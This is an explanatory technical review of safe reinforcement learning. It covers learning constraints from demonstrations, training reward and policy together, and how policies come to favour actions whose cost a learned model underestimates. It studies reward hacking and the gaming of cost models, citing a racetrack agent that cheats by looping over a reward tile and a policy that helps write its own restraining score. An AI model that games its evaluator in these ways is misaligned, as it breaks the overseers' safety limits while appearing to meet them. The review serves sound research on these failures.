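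To infer a constraint from that detour, the method assumes that experts choose among permitted routes with a probability that grows exponentially with reward. It then looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. If both bridges were open and the lower one were three times as likely to be chosen, the expert's choice of the upper bridge would have a probability of 1/4. Forbidding the lower bridge raises that probability to 1, while forbidding the upper bridge reduces it to 0, which discourages forbidding what experts do. A further term favours forbidding as little as possible.

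A neural network f gives each state and action a permission score between 0 and 1, and the learned cost is 1 − f. Training moves the network in the direction

(average of ∇log f over expert runs) − (average of ∇log f over the policy's runs),

where ∇ means the change in the network's parameters that would raise the quantity fastest. This raises permission for what experts do and lowers it for what the policy does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel.

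The policy and the constraint network both start with random parameters. In each round, the policy trains by PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the current cost, then generates a set of runs. The constraint network updates several times by comparing these runs with the expert demonstrations. Expert data alone contains no examples of what to avoid, which is one reason this family of methods trains the two networks together. When the policy takes a high-reward shortcut that no expert took, the constraint network can learn from the contrast to assign that shortcut a high cost.

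Retraining the policy after every small change to the constraint network would take too long. Anwar and colleagues reuse the old policy's runs for several updates and correct for their age by importance sampling, which weights each step by

w = f_new(s, a) / f_old(s, a).

If an update cuts a step's permission from 0.8 to 0.2, the step's weight falls to a quarter of what it was, because a policy retrained under the new constraint would rarely take that step. Without the weights, the network would keep lowering the permission for steps it had already ruled out.

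The correction becomes unreliable when the old and new policies would behave very differently, because a few heavily weighted steps can then dominate the average. The method therefore tracks the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are, and stops updating the constraint network when the divergence passes a threshold. The program then retrains the policy and uses it to produce new runs. The weights provide an estimated upper bound on the divergence, so the program can decide when to stop before the new policy is trained.

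In an ablation on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Anwar and colleagues removed importance sampling, early stopping or both, and varied how many constraint updates they allowed per round. They averaged five runs of each version and concluded from the reward and violation curves that both techniques were important. Even with good demonstrations, joint training can fail because the cost model or the policy changes too much based on out-of-date information about the other.

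With both parts in place, the method matched the experts on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a robot with 113 numbers in its state. It also stopped an agent on a racetrack from cheating by stepping back and forth over one reward tile instead of completing laps. A plain classifier, trained to tell expert runs from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

The more instructive baseline was adapted from imitation learning. It also trained jointly, and its policies were as good as the main method's. But when the researchers transferred its constraints from Ant to a simple point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs, the new policies broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, because the learned constraints were far too restrictive. Policies trained with the main method's transferred constraints performed at close to expert level. A good policy at the end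 of joint training is therefore weak evidence that its cost model is right, because the model only has to work for that one policy. Training a second policy from scratch with the same cost model is a harder test, and RLSF passed a version of it.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) got less favourable results when they tested the same joint method more widely in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using five robot tasks and two highway tasks built from recorded German traffic. They counted a run as a violation if the policy broke the constraint at all, which is stricter than the per-step average used in the original experiments. The policy never broke the constraint on Ant, but it did in 40% of HalfCheetah runs and 88% of runs with a swimming robot. On the highway, it broke a speed limit in 31% of runs and a minimum distance in 41%.

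Their own variant learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single estimate, and the policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from that range. It cut the HalfCheetah figure to zero and the swimmer's to 59%. Part of the difficulty is that demonstrations show what experts did, so the exact boundary has to be inferred. Real experts also make mistakes. When the researchers added violations to the demonstrations, the policies broke the constraint more often, although the original method held up better than the other methods until 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation.

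More recently, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, change the loop so that it learns a single value for each state and action, combining expected reward with an assessment of safety. They report that this compares favourably with earlier inverse constrained methods. As with other mixed scores, developers can't easily apply a separate cost limit to this value. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* mentions a related Bayesian method that infers constraints from people's preferences between demonstrations.

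### Learning a reward and a policy together

The case for joint training extends beyond safety. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that the usual stages of language-model training waste information. In standard RLHF, the language model first learns to imitate demonstrations. The reward model that guides its later training learns only from preference pairs, even though the demonstrations also show what people want.

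In the paper's example, two answers are equally good, so the ideal policy would pick each half the time. A hundred demonstrations split 50–50, but ten noisy preference judgements happen to split 6–4 in favour of the first answer. The imitation stage learns odds of 1:1, the reward model learns odds of 6:4, and the last stage multiplies them. The staged policy therefore picks the first answer 60% of the time, even though the much larger set of demonstrations was evenly split. If the two sources are pooled, the first answer has 56 votes out of 110, or about 51%.

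Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for reward parameters θ that maximise

w · (fit of the policy to the demonstrations) + (fit of the reward to the preferences),

where the policy must be the best one for the reward that θ defines. The weight w sets how much the demonstrations count. In practice the two sides alternate. The policy improves against the current reward, usually by PPO. The reward model then takes a step that raises the score of demonstrations, lowers the score of the policy's own output, and fits a sample of preference pairs. The demonstration part has the same form as the update in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, with reward in place of permission.

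If w is zero, the policy's behaviour doesn't affect the reward model, and the problem splits into the two ordinary stages. With this objective, alternation can help only if the policy's output contains information missing from the stored preferences. A staged pipeline could recover some of the lost information in other ways, for instance by treating each demonstration as preferable to an answer from the starting model.

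AIHF's gains over the staged pipeline were clearest with small models and little data. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, and scored its answers with the reward model from the Safe RLHF project. AIHF scored 1.167 and the staged pipeline scored 0.710. With 10,000 pairs, the scores were 1.190 and 0.896, so the staged pipeline gained more from the extra preferences, as the argument implies. In robot tasks, AIHF started from a random policy and overtook staged training that started from a policy already trained to imitate the experts.

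With a 7-billion-parameter model, AIHF averaged 64.75% over six standard benchmarks, while the staged comparison averaged 61.68% and the starting model 59.46%. A simpler variant, which fits both kinds of data with one loss and has no separate reward model, reached 64.29%. At that scale, most of the benefit seems to come from combining the data and little from the alternating loop. The loop mattered with the smaller model, where the same variant scored only 0.752 and 0.798.

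Another experiment looked at distribution shift. The researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, a task where the true reward is known, and used each method's reward model to score its own policy's output. AIHF's scores had nearly the same distribution as the true rewards, as joint training is meant to achieve, while the staged reward model's scores matched it poorly.

However, AIHF learns a reward rather than a constraint. A constrained version would also need safety labels to set the zero point of its cost model, as Safe RLHF did. Joint training barely improved the reward model's ability to judge safety. On a standard test of reward models, it scored 63.98% in the safety category, compared with 63.69% for ordinary preference training. The reasoning score improved more, from 69.22% to 76.75%.

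*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a reward model for mathematical reasoning on 58,700 labelled answers, then updates it at every step of policy training. At each step, a rule-based checker picks one of the policy's correct answers, and an assistant model rewrites it to make it wrong. The reward model is then trained to score the original above the altered copy. The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, though it missed 204 other correct ones.

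The reported gain in average accuracy was a modest 0.54% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One reason may be that the wrong answers come from the assistant model rather than the policy, so the reward model doesn't train directly on the policy's own wrong answers, including any it has wrongly scored highly. Safety training would also need a substitute for the checker, since no simple rule reliably identifies safe behaviour when the cost has to be learned.

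### One network for both jobs

Joint training could go further and put the policy and the reward model in the same network. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried this at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using the language model GPT-2, which they trained to continue stories and summarise articles. A shared network would need less computation, because one pass could produce both the text and the score. They also hoped the reward model would improve along with the policy and stay strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it.

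Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network for both the reward model and the policy. These attempts failed, which they attributed to an imbalance in the data. They had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy, or about 33 episodes per label. To keep the shared network good at scoring, they would have had to repeat the same labels many times, and the network would then have memorised them instead of learning what people prefer. They went back to two networks that started from the same pretrained model. The imbalance would be just as severe for a cost model that depends on human judgement.

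Newer systems use one network for both the policy and the evaluator when labels are easy to get. *OASES* (2026) trains a single language model both to search for information and to evaluate how a search is going. At each stage of a search, the model tries to answer the original question from what it has found so far, and a program compares the attempt with a known correct answer. Every search therefore produces its own evaluation data, which avoids the shortage of labels that caused the GPT-2 experiments to fail. The evaluator also always trains on situations that the current policy reaches.

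*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) uses one objective to train both an agent's actions and the guidance it writes to itself. That guidance also contributes to the agent's reward, with a weight that follows a schedule during training. This design would be risky for a safety cost without outside labels, because the policy would help write the score that is supposed to restrain it.

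Ziegler and colleagues also found it hard to keep people in a training loop. In some experiments they pretrained the reward model, then updated it with fresh labels while the policy trained. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and they could often find faults only by switching off the live labelling. The labelling company had to return judgements quickly, so the reward model had sometimes trained on a careless worker's answers before anyone noticed. The team planned to work in batches from then on, freezing the reward model while the policy trained and collecting new labels in between, much as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

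## How a policy picks out the cost model's underestimates

A policy trains against cost estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whether the cost model is frozen or still being trained. Training steers the policy towards actions whose cost the model underestimates, even when the model's errors average zero.

Suppose two policies each have a true cost of 12, and each policy's estimate has an equal chance of being 10 or 14, independent of the other. If a developer picks the policy with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 14 only when both are 14, which happens a quarter of the time, and 10 otherwise. It therefore averages 11, so choosing the lower of two unbiased estimates underestimates the true cost by 1 on average.

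### The minimum of noisy estimates

The same thing happens with any number of candidates. Let Ĉᵢ = Cᵢ + εᵢ be the estimated cost of candidate policy i, where the error εᵢ averages zero. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for any particular candidate j, so

E[minᵢ Ĉᵢ] ≤ E[Ĉⱼ] = Cⱼ.

This holds for every j, including the candidate with the lowest true cost. Therefore

E[minᵢ Ĉᵢ] ≤ minᵢ Cᵢ.

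The two sides are equal only if the candidate with the lowest true cost always has the lowest estimate. Otherwise the lowest estimate is too low on average, because the true cost of the candidate it selects is at least minᵢ Cᵢ. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces the argument to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz. In the better-known version of the argument, a system that searches for high reward overestimates the reward it will get.

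A real policy changes in small steps that each follow the slope of the estimates, rather than choosing from a list. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an argument about such steps from earlier work on rewards. It compares two small steps of equal size from the same policy, one that lowers the true cost as fast as possible and one that lowers the estimated cost as fast as possible. The second step reaches an estimated cost at least as low as the first step's, and a true cost at least as high. So if the estimates were accurate on average to begin with, they are too low for the policy that training produces.

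Wu and colleagues point out that the policy minimises estimated cost whenever the Lagrange multiplier λ is above zero. Raising λ therefore pushes the policy harder towards safer behaviour, but also towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates.

### How accuracy and search trade off

Suppose every candidate policy has a true cost of 12 and the limit is 10, so none should pass. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate wrongly passes if its error is −2 or lower, which has a probability of 0.159. If p is that probability, the chance that at least one of n candidates passes is

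1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Standard deviation of errors | Candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Lowest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.159 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.82 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.21 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 9.5 |

If better training halves the size of the cost model's errors, the chance that at least one of ten candidates wrongly passes falls from 0.82 to 0.21. Searching 100 candidates instead of ten raises that chance to 0.90, even with the smaller errors. Adding a safe candidate wouldn't help if it earned less reward than an unsafe one that had passed, because training would still reinforce the unsafe one more.

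If the errors are normally distributed, a modest gain in accuracy offsets a large increase in the number of candidates searched. The standard deviation would have to fall from 1 to about 0.7 to bring the chance back to 0.21 with 100 candidates, and to about 0.5 with 10,000. Better accuracy may help less with real cost models, because they can make rare, very large errors that a normal distribution practically rules out. If 1% of candidates have a grossly low estimate, a search over 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, however accurate the other estimates are.

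Pretraining the cost model reduces its errors before the policy begins its search. With joint training, the errors are larger at first, but the policy has not yet searched very far. Which schedule does better depends on how quickly the errors shrink compared with how quickly the search widens.

### When errors are correlated

Neural networks usually give similar behaviour similar estimates, so their errors on similar policies are correlated. Searching a thousand nearly identical policies therefore gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of finding an underestimate. In the example with ten candidates and a standard deviation of 2, the chance that at least one passes drops from 0.82 to about 0.54 if half the variance of each error is common to all ten. If the errors are identical, the chance is 0.159 for any number of candidates.

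However, identical errors also mean that when one unsafe candidate passes, they all do, so a developer who compares candidates with one another will find nothing odd. For instance, a cost model that underestimates the danger of close overtakes in general will pass every policy that makes them.

Correlation also matters within a single policy, whose cost is an average over many situations. Independent errors would cancel out over 100 situations if the policy's actions were chosen at random, but training selects the action separately in each situation and favors underestimates each time. Averaging therefore reduces the random variation in the estimate but not the bias. Suppose a policy picks the action with the lowest estimate from ten in each of 100 situations, every action truly costs 12, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Its average estimated cost will be about 8.9, and rarely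 more than 0.3 away from that, so the estimate will almost certainly meet a limit of 10 even though the true cost is 12.

With a standard deviation of 1, the average would be about 10.5 and the policy would almost certainly fail, as it should. With 100 actions to choose from in each situation, the average would be about 9.5 and the policy would pass again.

### Why a limit is more fragile than a reward

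Suppose two routes have true rewards of 20 and 15, and a reward model estimates 12 and 7. Both estimates are far too low, but the policy still picks the better route. Now suppose the routes have true costs of 12 and 8, the cost limit is 10, and a cost model estimates 9 and 5. The ranking is again correct, but the first route passes when it should fail. Wu and colleagues note that a reward estimate can be useful if it ranks the options correctly, whereas training compares a cost estimate with an absolute number.

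This contrast is slightly overstated, because training combines the two estimates in R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), so the sizes of reward differences matter as well as their order. But adding the same constant to every reward does no harm, as in Safe RLHF, and if every reward doubles, λ can double to match. Training has no similar way to compensate for a cost estimate that is 3 too low.

The multiplier can make the error worse. Take a policy with a true cost of 12, an estimated cost of 9 and a limit of 10. With λ at 1 and a step size of 0.1, the correct update is

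λ ← 1 + 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 1.2,

but the actual update is

λ ← 1 + 0.1 × (9 − 10) = 0.9.

The policy is breaking the limit, yet λ, the weight on cost, has fallen. If neither the true cost nor the predicted cost changes for five updates, λ falls to 0.5 when it should have risen to 2. Suppose an overtake adds 3 to the reward and 2 to the cost. At λ = 2, its net effect is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the policy would stop doing it. At λ = 0.5, the net effect is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the policy learns to do it more often.

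If the cost model overestimates the cost, the policy can become more and more cautious without ever having broken the limit. For example, if the true cost is 9, the estimate is 12 and the limit is between them, λ keeps rising.

### Measuring the underestimates

The best measurements of underestimation are for cost critics, which forecast total future cost, in simulators that report the cost of every step. To find a critic's error, researchers run the current policy many times, average the total discounted cost of the runs, and subtract that average from the critic's forecast.

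Wu and colleagues did this with 100 episodes per measurement. They tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning that it reuses experience from earlier policies. It therefore needs less data, but the critic's errors are larger because the stored behaviour differs from the current policy's. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy did badly at staying within the limit.

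Critics also spread errors in a way that cost models do not. A critic learns each forecast partly from its own forecast for the next step, so an underestimate in one state lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it. If every update were 0.1 too low and the discount factor were 0.99, the errors could add up to an underestimate of 10.

To counter this, Wu and colleagues trained several critics on the same data, with different random starting weights, and replaced the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

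Ĉ_UCB = (mean of the critics' estimates) + k × (standard deviation of the estimates).

Suppose four critics estimate 7, 9, 9 and 11 for a policy whose true cost is 12. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1.41. An upper bound set at the mean plus k standard deviations is 9.7 at k = 0.5, which still passes a limit of 10, and 11.8 at k = 2, which fails. Training against this bound also favours behaviour that the critics agree has a low cost, so a low estimate that comes from one critic's random error helps the policy less.

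Using this bound lowers reward because it rules out some safe policies. A policy with a true cost of 9.5 is safe, but if the critics' estimates average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, its bound at k = 0.5 is 10.25 and training rejects it. When Wu and colleagues varied k, larger values generally reduced cost, but overly large values limited reward.

They try to recover the reward with a second change, which makes the penalty respond at once to the gap between the bound and the limit. In place of λ, the policy update uses

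max(0, λ + b(Ĉ_UCB − d)),

where b is a fixed constant. With λ = 1 and b = 10, a bound 0.2 above the limit triples the penalty weight to 3, and a bound 0.2 below the limit cuts it to zero. This reduces the swings that occur while λ catches up. The policy then stays in roughly the same region for longer and collects more data there, so the critics come to agree and the safety margin shrinks. In their experiments, the critics' disagreement did fall towards zero and the bound moved down towards the true cost.

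Wu and colleagues call the full method Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). They tested it on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles or stay below a speed limit, with six runs per task. CAL clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods when data was limited. It also matched the best on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour, with far fewer samples and violations. None of those on-policy methods met the safety limit on every task, although one earned more reward than CAL on several tasks.

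The ablation is the most direct evidence that the correction matters. With k set to zero, violations rose significantly, and on two of the tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the policy never settled within the limit. CAL also updates its networks more often per sample than the rival methods do by default, which could have explained its advantage. But giving the rival methods more updates improved their reward without improving their constraint satisfaction.

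CAL also ran on a real advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. It had to maximise what advertisers paid while meeting each one's target return on investment, and the researchers could update it only once a week. In the last two weeks it missed the targets at rates of 18.15% and 17.26%, compared with 19.50% to 23.12% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of them. CAL therefore accounted for uncertainty without earning less reward than the other methods, but a violation rate above 17% is still high.

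### A memory of dangerous states

Like methods that reuse old data, methods that learn from the current policy's behaviour can also underestimate cost. Gao and colleagues tested two of them, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, a version of the multiplier that also reacts to how fast the cost is changing. They compared each critic's estimate with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both critics consistently underestimated cost by a significant margin during training in several environments.

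Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), raises the estimate near places where the policy has already incurred a cost. After each round, the program stores the states that had a positive cost. It then compares each new state with the ten nearest stored ones and adds an extra cost of

√(sum of ξ / (l² + ξ) over the ten),

where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. A state identical to all ten gets an extra cost of 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 from each of them the extra cost is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. The program then rescales these values to keep training stable.

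A weight β controls how much of the extra cost reaches the critic. β goes up if the last estimate was below the actual cost and down if it was above. β also shrinks over time, so the extra cost eventually disappears.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six runs of ten million steps for each method. In their learning curves, MICE had far fewer violations than the comparison methods, with similar or better reward. In the four speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its estimation error also approached zero, which supports their explanation that better estimates reduced the violations.

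They also prove an upper limit on the true cost after each update:

C(π_new) ≤ d − I + γε√(2φ) / (1 − γ)².

Here, I is the total extra cost, φ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any one state. With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε were 0.1, the cost could exceed the limit by about 140 without violating the guarantee. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for MICE than the proof is.

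In one comparison, they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell in each case, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A larger safety margin did not reliably make the policy safer, perhaps because a constant gives the policy no information about which states are dangerous.

In the other, they trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the critics' errors were still correlated. The higher of two independent estimates with a standard deviation of 2 averages 1.13 above the true value, which offsets part of the underestimate. If the correlation between the errors is 0.9, the higher estimate averages only 0.36 above it. Ensembles like the one in CAL have the same weakness. If every critic makes the same mistake, the standard deviation of their estimates is zero and the upper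 confidence bound adds nothing.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, mention this limitation of their own method, COX-Q, which pools the forecasts of several critics. They also found that, on navigation tasks where costs were rare, critics underestimated cost early in training while the policies broke the cost limit. They call underestimation "the major bottleneck" in such tasks, ahead of how the policy explores. Wu and colleagues noticed something similar in PointButton2, where even the upper confidence bound did not overestimate cost at first because the critics had seen too few costs to learn from.

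The experiments with CAL, MICE and COX-Q used cost critics with known step costs, and not every remedy carries over to learned cost models. Developers can train several cost models on the same labels and use their disagreement, but MICE needs actual costs to compare with its estimates when it adjusts β. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that step costs may be noisy outside a simulator. They suggest storing states by their expected total cost instead, which would smooth out isolated errors but not a consistent underestimate.

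### Uncertainty penalties and over-caution

Instead of correcting the estimates, a developer can add a penalty to the uncertain ones. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) does this for a policy that plans inside a learned simulator, which may mispredict an action's outcome. The method replaces each step's cost c with c + κu, where u measures the simulator's uncertainty and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

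In small environments, they prove that if u is large enough, any policy that meets the limit on the inflated cost also meets it on the true cost with high probability. The same holds for every policy tried during training. But u has to be large. In a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, their formula at 95% confidence gives u = 0.89 for a move that the policy has tried 100 times, and still 0.09 after 10,000 tries. The cost limit in their grid experiments was 0.1. Ma and colleagues note that a penalty of this size can leave no policy that meets the limit.

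In practice they use a smaller penalty and adjust κ after each episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(C(π) − d)),

where α is a small step size and C(π) is the cost measured in the real environment. In 100 randomly generated grids, this version never broke the limit during training and came very close to the best possible reward. Fixed values of κ led to both more violations and less reward, because a penalty that was too weak for one grid was too strong for another.

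On HalfCheetah, with a cost limit of 152, the adaptive method finished at a cost of 144.3 and broke the limit in 1.7 of its 100 training episodes on average. PPO-Lagrangian finished at 150.7 with about the same reward, but needed 1,000 episodes and broke the limit in 108 of them. With κ fixed at 0 or 0.1, the robot often exceeded the limit, and with κ fixed at 10 it hardly learned to run.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) makes the critic's risk estimates cautious. Training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. If the policy starts to favour an action because its risk is underestimated, training therefore pushes that estimate up. Estimates for the stored actions are less affected because the critic is trained on their real outcomes.

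In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of critic tends to raise estimates almost everywhere. A policy learns from differences between estimates, so if every nearby action has a similarly high estimate, the policy can't tell which ones are safer and stops improving. Their Uncertain Safety Critic raises estimates mainly where it is uncertain, and doubles the increase where the predicted cost is above average. It also fills in its least certain estimates from similar cases where it is more certain.

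On the CarGoal2 driving task, they compared the slopes of each critic's estimates with those of the true cost. The mean squared error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. The conservative critic separated safe from unsafe areas best, but its slopes gave the policy the least accurate directions for moving from unsafe areas to safe ones.

The results for the policies themselves are more mixed. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

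| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
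| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic usually earned more reward, but its average cost was above the limit in four of the six tasks. The conservative critic had a higher cost than the ordinary critic in four tasks. As with the constants in the MICE experiment, raising the estimated cost did not reliably lower the true cost.

Too much caution can also keep a policy from finishing its task. In simulated overtaking tests by Li, Kooij and Spaan, a risk-averse method called ORAC collided in 97 of 2,000 runs, about the same as COX-Q's 99, but it ran out of time in 887 runs, while COX-Q never did. CAL had 186 collisions and one timeout. The researchers trained each method only once for these tests, so small differences mean little, but the gap in timeouts between ORAC and the other two methods is large.

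Developers can also limit the policy's search. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy entirely from stored data and penalises it for moving away from the behaviour in that data. It also pretrains pessimistic cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound like the one in CAL. On four speed-limit tasks, the resulting policies stayed within the limit and scored between 0.68 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the best run in the data. CPQ, an older method that relies on pessimistic estimates, stayed within the limit on three of the tasks but scored only 0.08 on one of them and −1.01 on another. On the fourth task, its cost was 14.7 times the limit.

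Guo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to the data. But the worked example suggests why staying close should help, since a policy with fewer candidates to choose from has fewer underestimates to find. Safe RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the search in the same way. The drawback is that the policy may never reach better behaviour further from where it started.

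## How errors build up when the policy chooses the training data

In joint training, the policy searches for behaviour with low estimated cost, and this determines which behaviour the evaluator labels next. Those labels change the cost model, which then steers the policy towards the next batch of behaviour. If the cost model is wrong about some behaviour, the error can last as long as the policy avoids that behaviour, because the evaluator won't label it.

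### A problem with three regions

Suppose a policy visits one of three regions in each episode. Region A is safe with low reward, B is dangerous with high reward, and C is safe with high reward. The early cost model wrongly rates B as safe and C as dangerous.

| Region | Reward | True cost | Early estimate | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |

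Each region's score is its reward minus λ times its estimated cost, and the policy always picks the region with the highest score. After each visit, the evaluator labels the region with its true cost, and the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards that label. For now, λ stays at 10.

The policy starts in B, where it takes three real violations to correct the error. Their labels raise B's estimate from 0.1 to 0.33, 0.49 and then 0.62, which lowers B's score to 1.8. That is below A's score, so the policy moves to A.

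From then on, the policy never leaves A. The estimate for C stays at 0.9, and the policy earns 2 per episode when it could safely earn 8. The estimate for B also stays at 0.62, well below the true cost of 1, because B got no new labels once its estimate was high enough to keep the policy out.

With a frozen cost model, the policy would go to B in every episode and neither estimate would change. Fresh labels therefore tend to correct underestimates, though the policy commits violations in the process, and to leave overestimates in place. Chirra and colleagues suspected this pattern when their policies became too cautious.

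An adjustable multiplier can eventually move the policy out of A. If the cost limit is slightly above zero, the policy's cost in A is below it, so λ slowly falls. Once λ drops below 9.67, B has the highest score again, and the policy returns to B, where it commits another violation and produces another label. After five such returns, B's estimate is 0.91, which is higher than C's. When λ then falls below 6.67, the policy tries C, which turns out to be safe, and stays there. By then it has committed eight violations in total. If the limit were exactly zero, λ would not fall and the policy would remain in A.

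### Why overestimates last

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. People and organisations stop trying options that have gone badly, so they rarely discover that a bad first impression was wrong. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that this bias arises even when the learner only samples an option less when it looks bad, rather than avoiding it completely.

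Denrell's example uses payoffs, but it works the same way for costs. Suppose a region's true average cost is 0 and single observations have a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes the cost twice, then observes it ten more times if the average so far is below zero, but only once more if it is above zero. The learner's final estimate is the average of all its observations. On average, this estimate is 0.141 too high, and 58.7% of learners overestimate the cost.

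The bias arises because the first average keeps more weight when fewer observations follow it. A first average of −1 is followed by ten more observations and shrinks to about −0.17, while a first average of +1 is followed by only one and shrinks to about +0.67. The bias is larger when observations are noisier, and it shrinks as samples accumulate. Bayesian learners, who allow correctly for sample size, have no bias on average, but in Denrell's analysis most of them would still overestimate the cost.

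Choosing a policy based on noisy cost estimates has the opposite effect, making the chosen policy's cost look too low. Both effects can occur in one training run, so that the model underestimates cost in the states the policy visits and overestimates it elsewhere.

The three-region example depends on three assumptions. The labels have to come only from the policy's own behaviour, because a recording of someone else driving safely through C would correct the error. The labels also have to be accurate, because the policy would stay in B if the evaluator kept missing the danger there. Finally, the overestimate has to be large, because at λ = 10 the policy would still move to C after leaving B if the estimate for C were below 0.6, and labels collected there would then lower the estimate.

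The example also treats each region separately, whereas a neural network generalizes from one situation to similar ones. If C resembles A, safe labels from A will lower C's estimate. If C resembles B, as a safe overtake resembles a dangerous one, the labels that correct B's estimate will raise C's further.

The same loop affects reward models, but in the opposite direction. Answers with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback data, while those with underestimated rewards disappear. Researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift because the system's own learning changes the data it learns from. Errors can accumulate, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the policy stops producing varied answers.

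### What exploration changes

Suppose the policy in the three-region problem picks a region at random in 3% of episodes, so it randomly visits C about once every 100 episodes. Two visits lower C's estimate from 0.9 to 0.51, which is enough to make C the best option. This correction takes about 200 episodes, during which the policy also randomly visits B about twice and so commits about two more violations.

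Most language-model training has no separate exploration step. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes the usual approach as passive exploration, in which the only variety comes from randomness in the policy's own answers. The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps to preserve that variety. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the best policy under such a penalty has the form

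π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(q f(a)),

where π₀ is the starting model, f(a) is a score between 0 and 1 for answer a, and q is larger when the penalty is weaker. The probability of any answer therefore stays within a factor of e^q of its original value. If the starting model would choose C a third of the time, a policy with q = 1 chooses it at least 12% of the time. With q = 10, its share could fall to one in 66,000.

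Ordinary sampling is then provably enough to learn efficiently, without a bonus for exploring. The total loss from imperfect policies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, though the bound also contains the factor e^q. The proof assumes that the preference model can represent the true preferences. In the algorithm, the second answer in each comparison always comes from the starting model, so feedback continues to cover that model's behaviour even as the policy changes.

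A safety cost weakens this protection. If reward and cost both lie between 0 and 1, the score r − λc has a range of 1 + λ, and the guaranteed minimum share shrinks by a factor of e^(q(1 + λ)) instead of e^q. At q = 1 and λ = 10, C's share could be as low as one in 180,000. A large λ can almost stop the policy from exploring behaviour that the cost model wrongly rates as dangerous.

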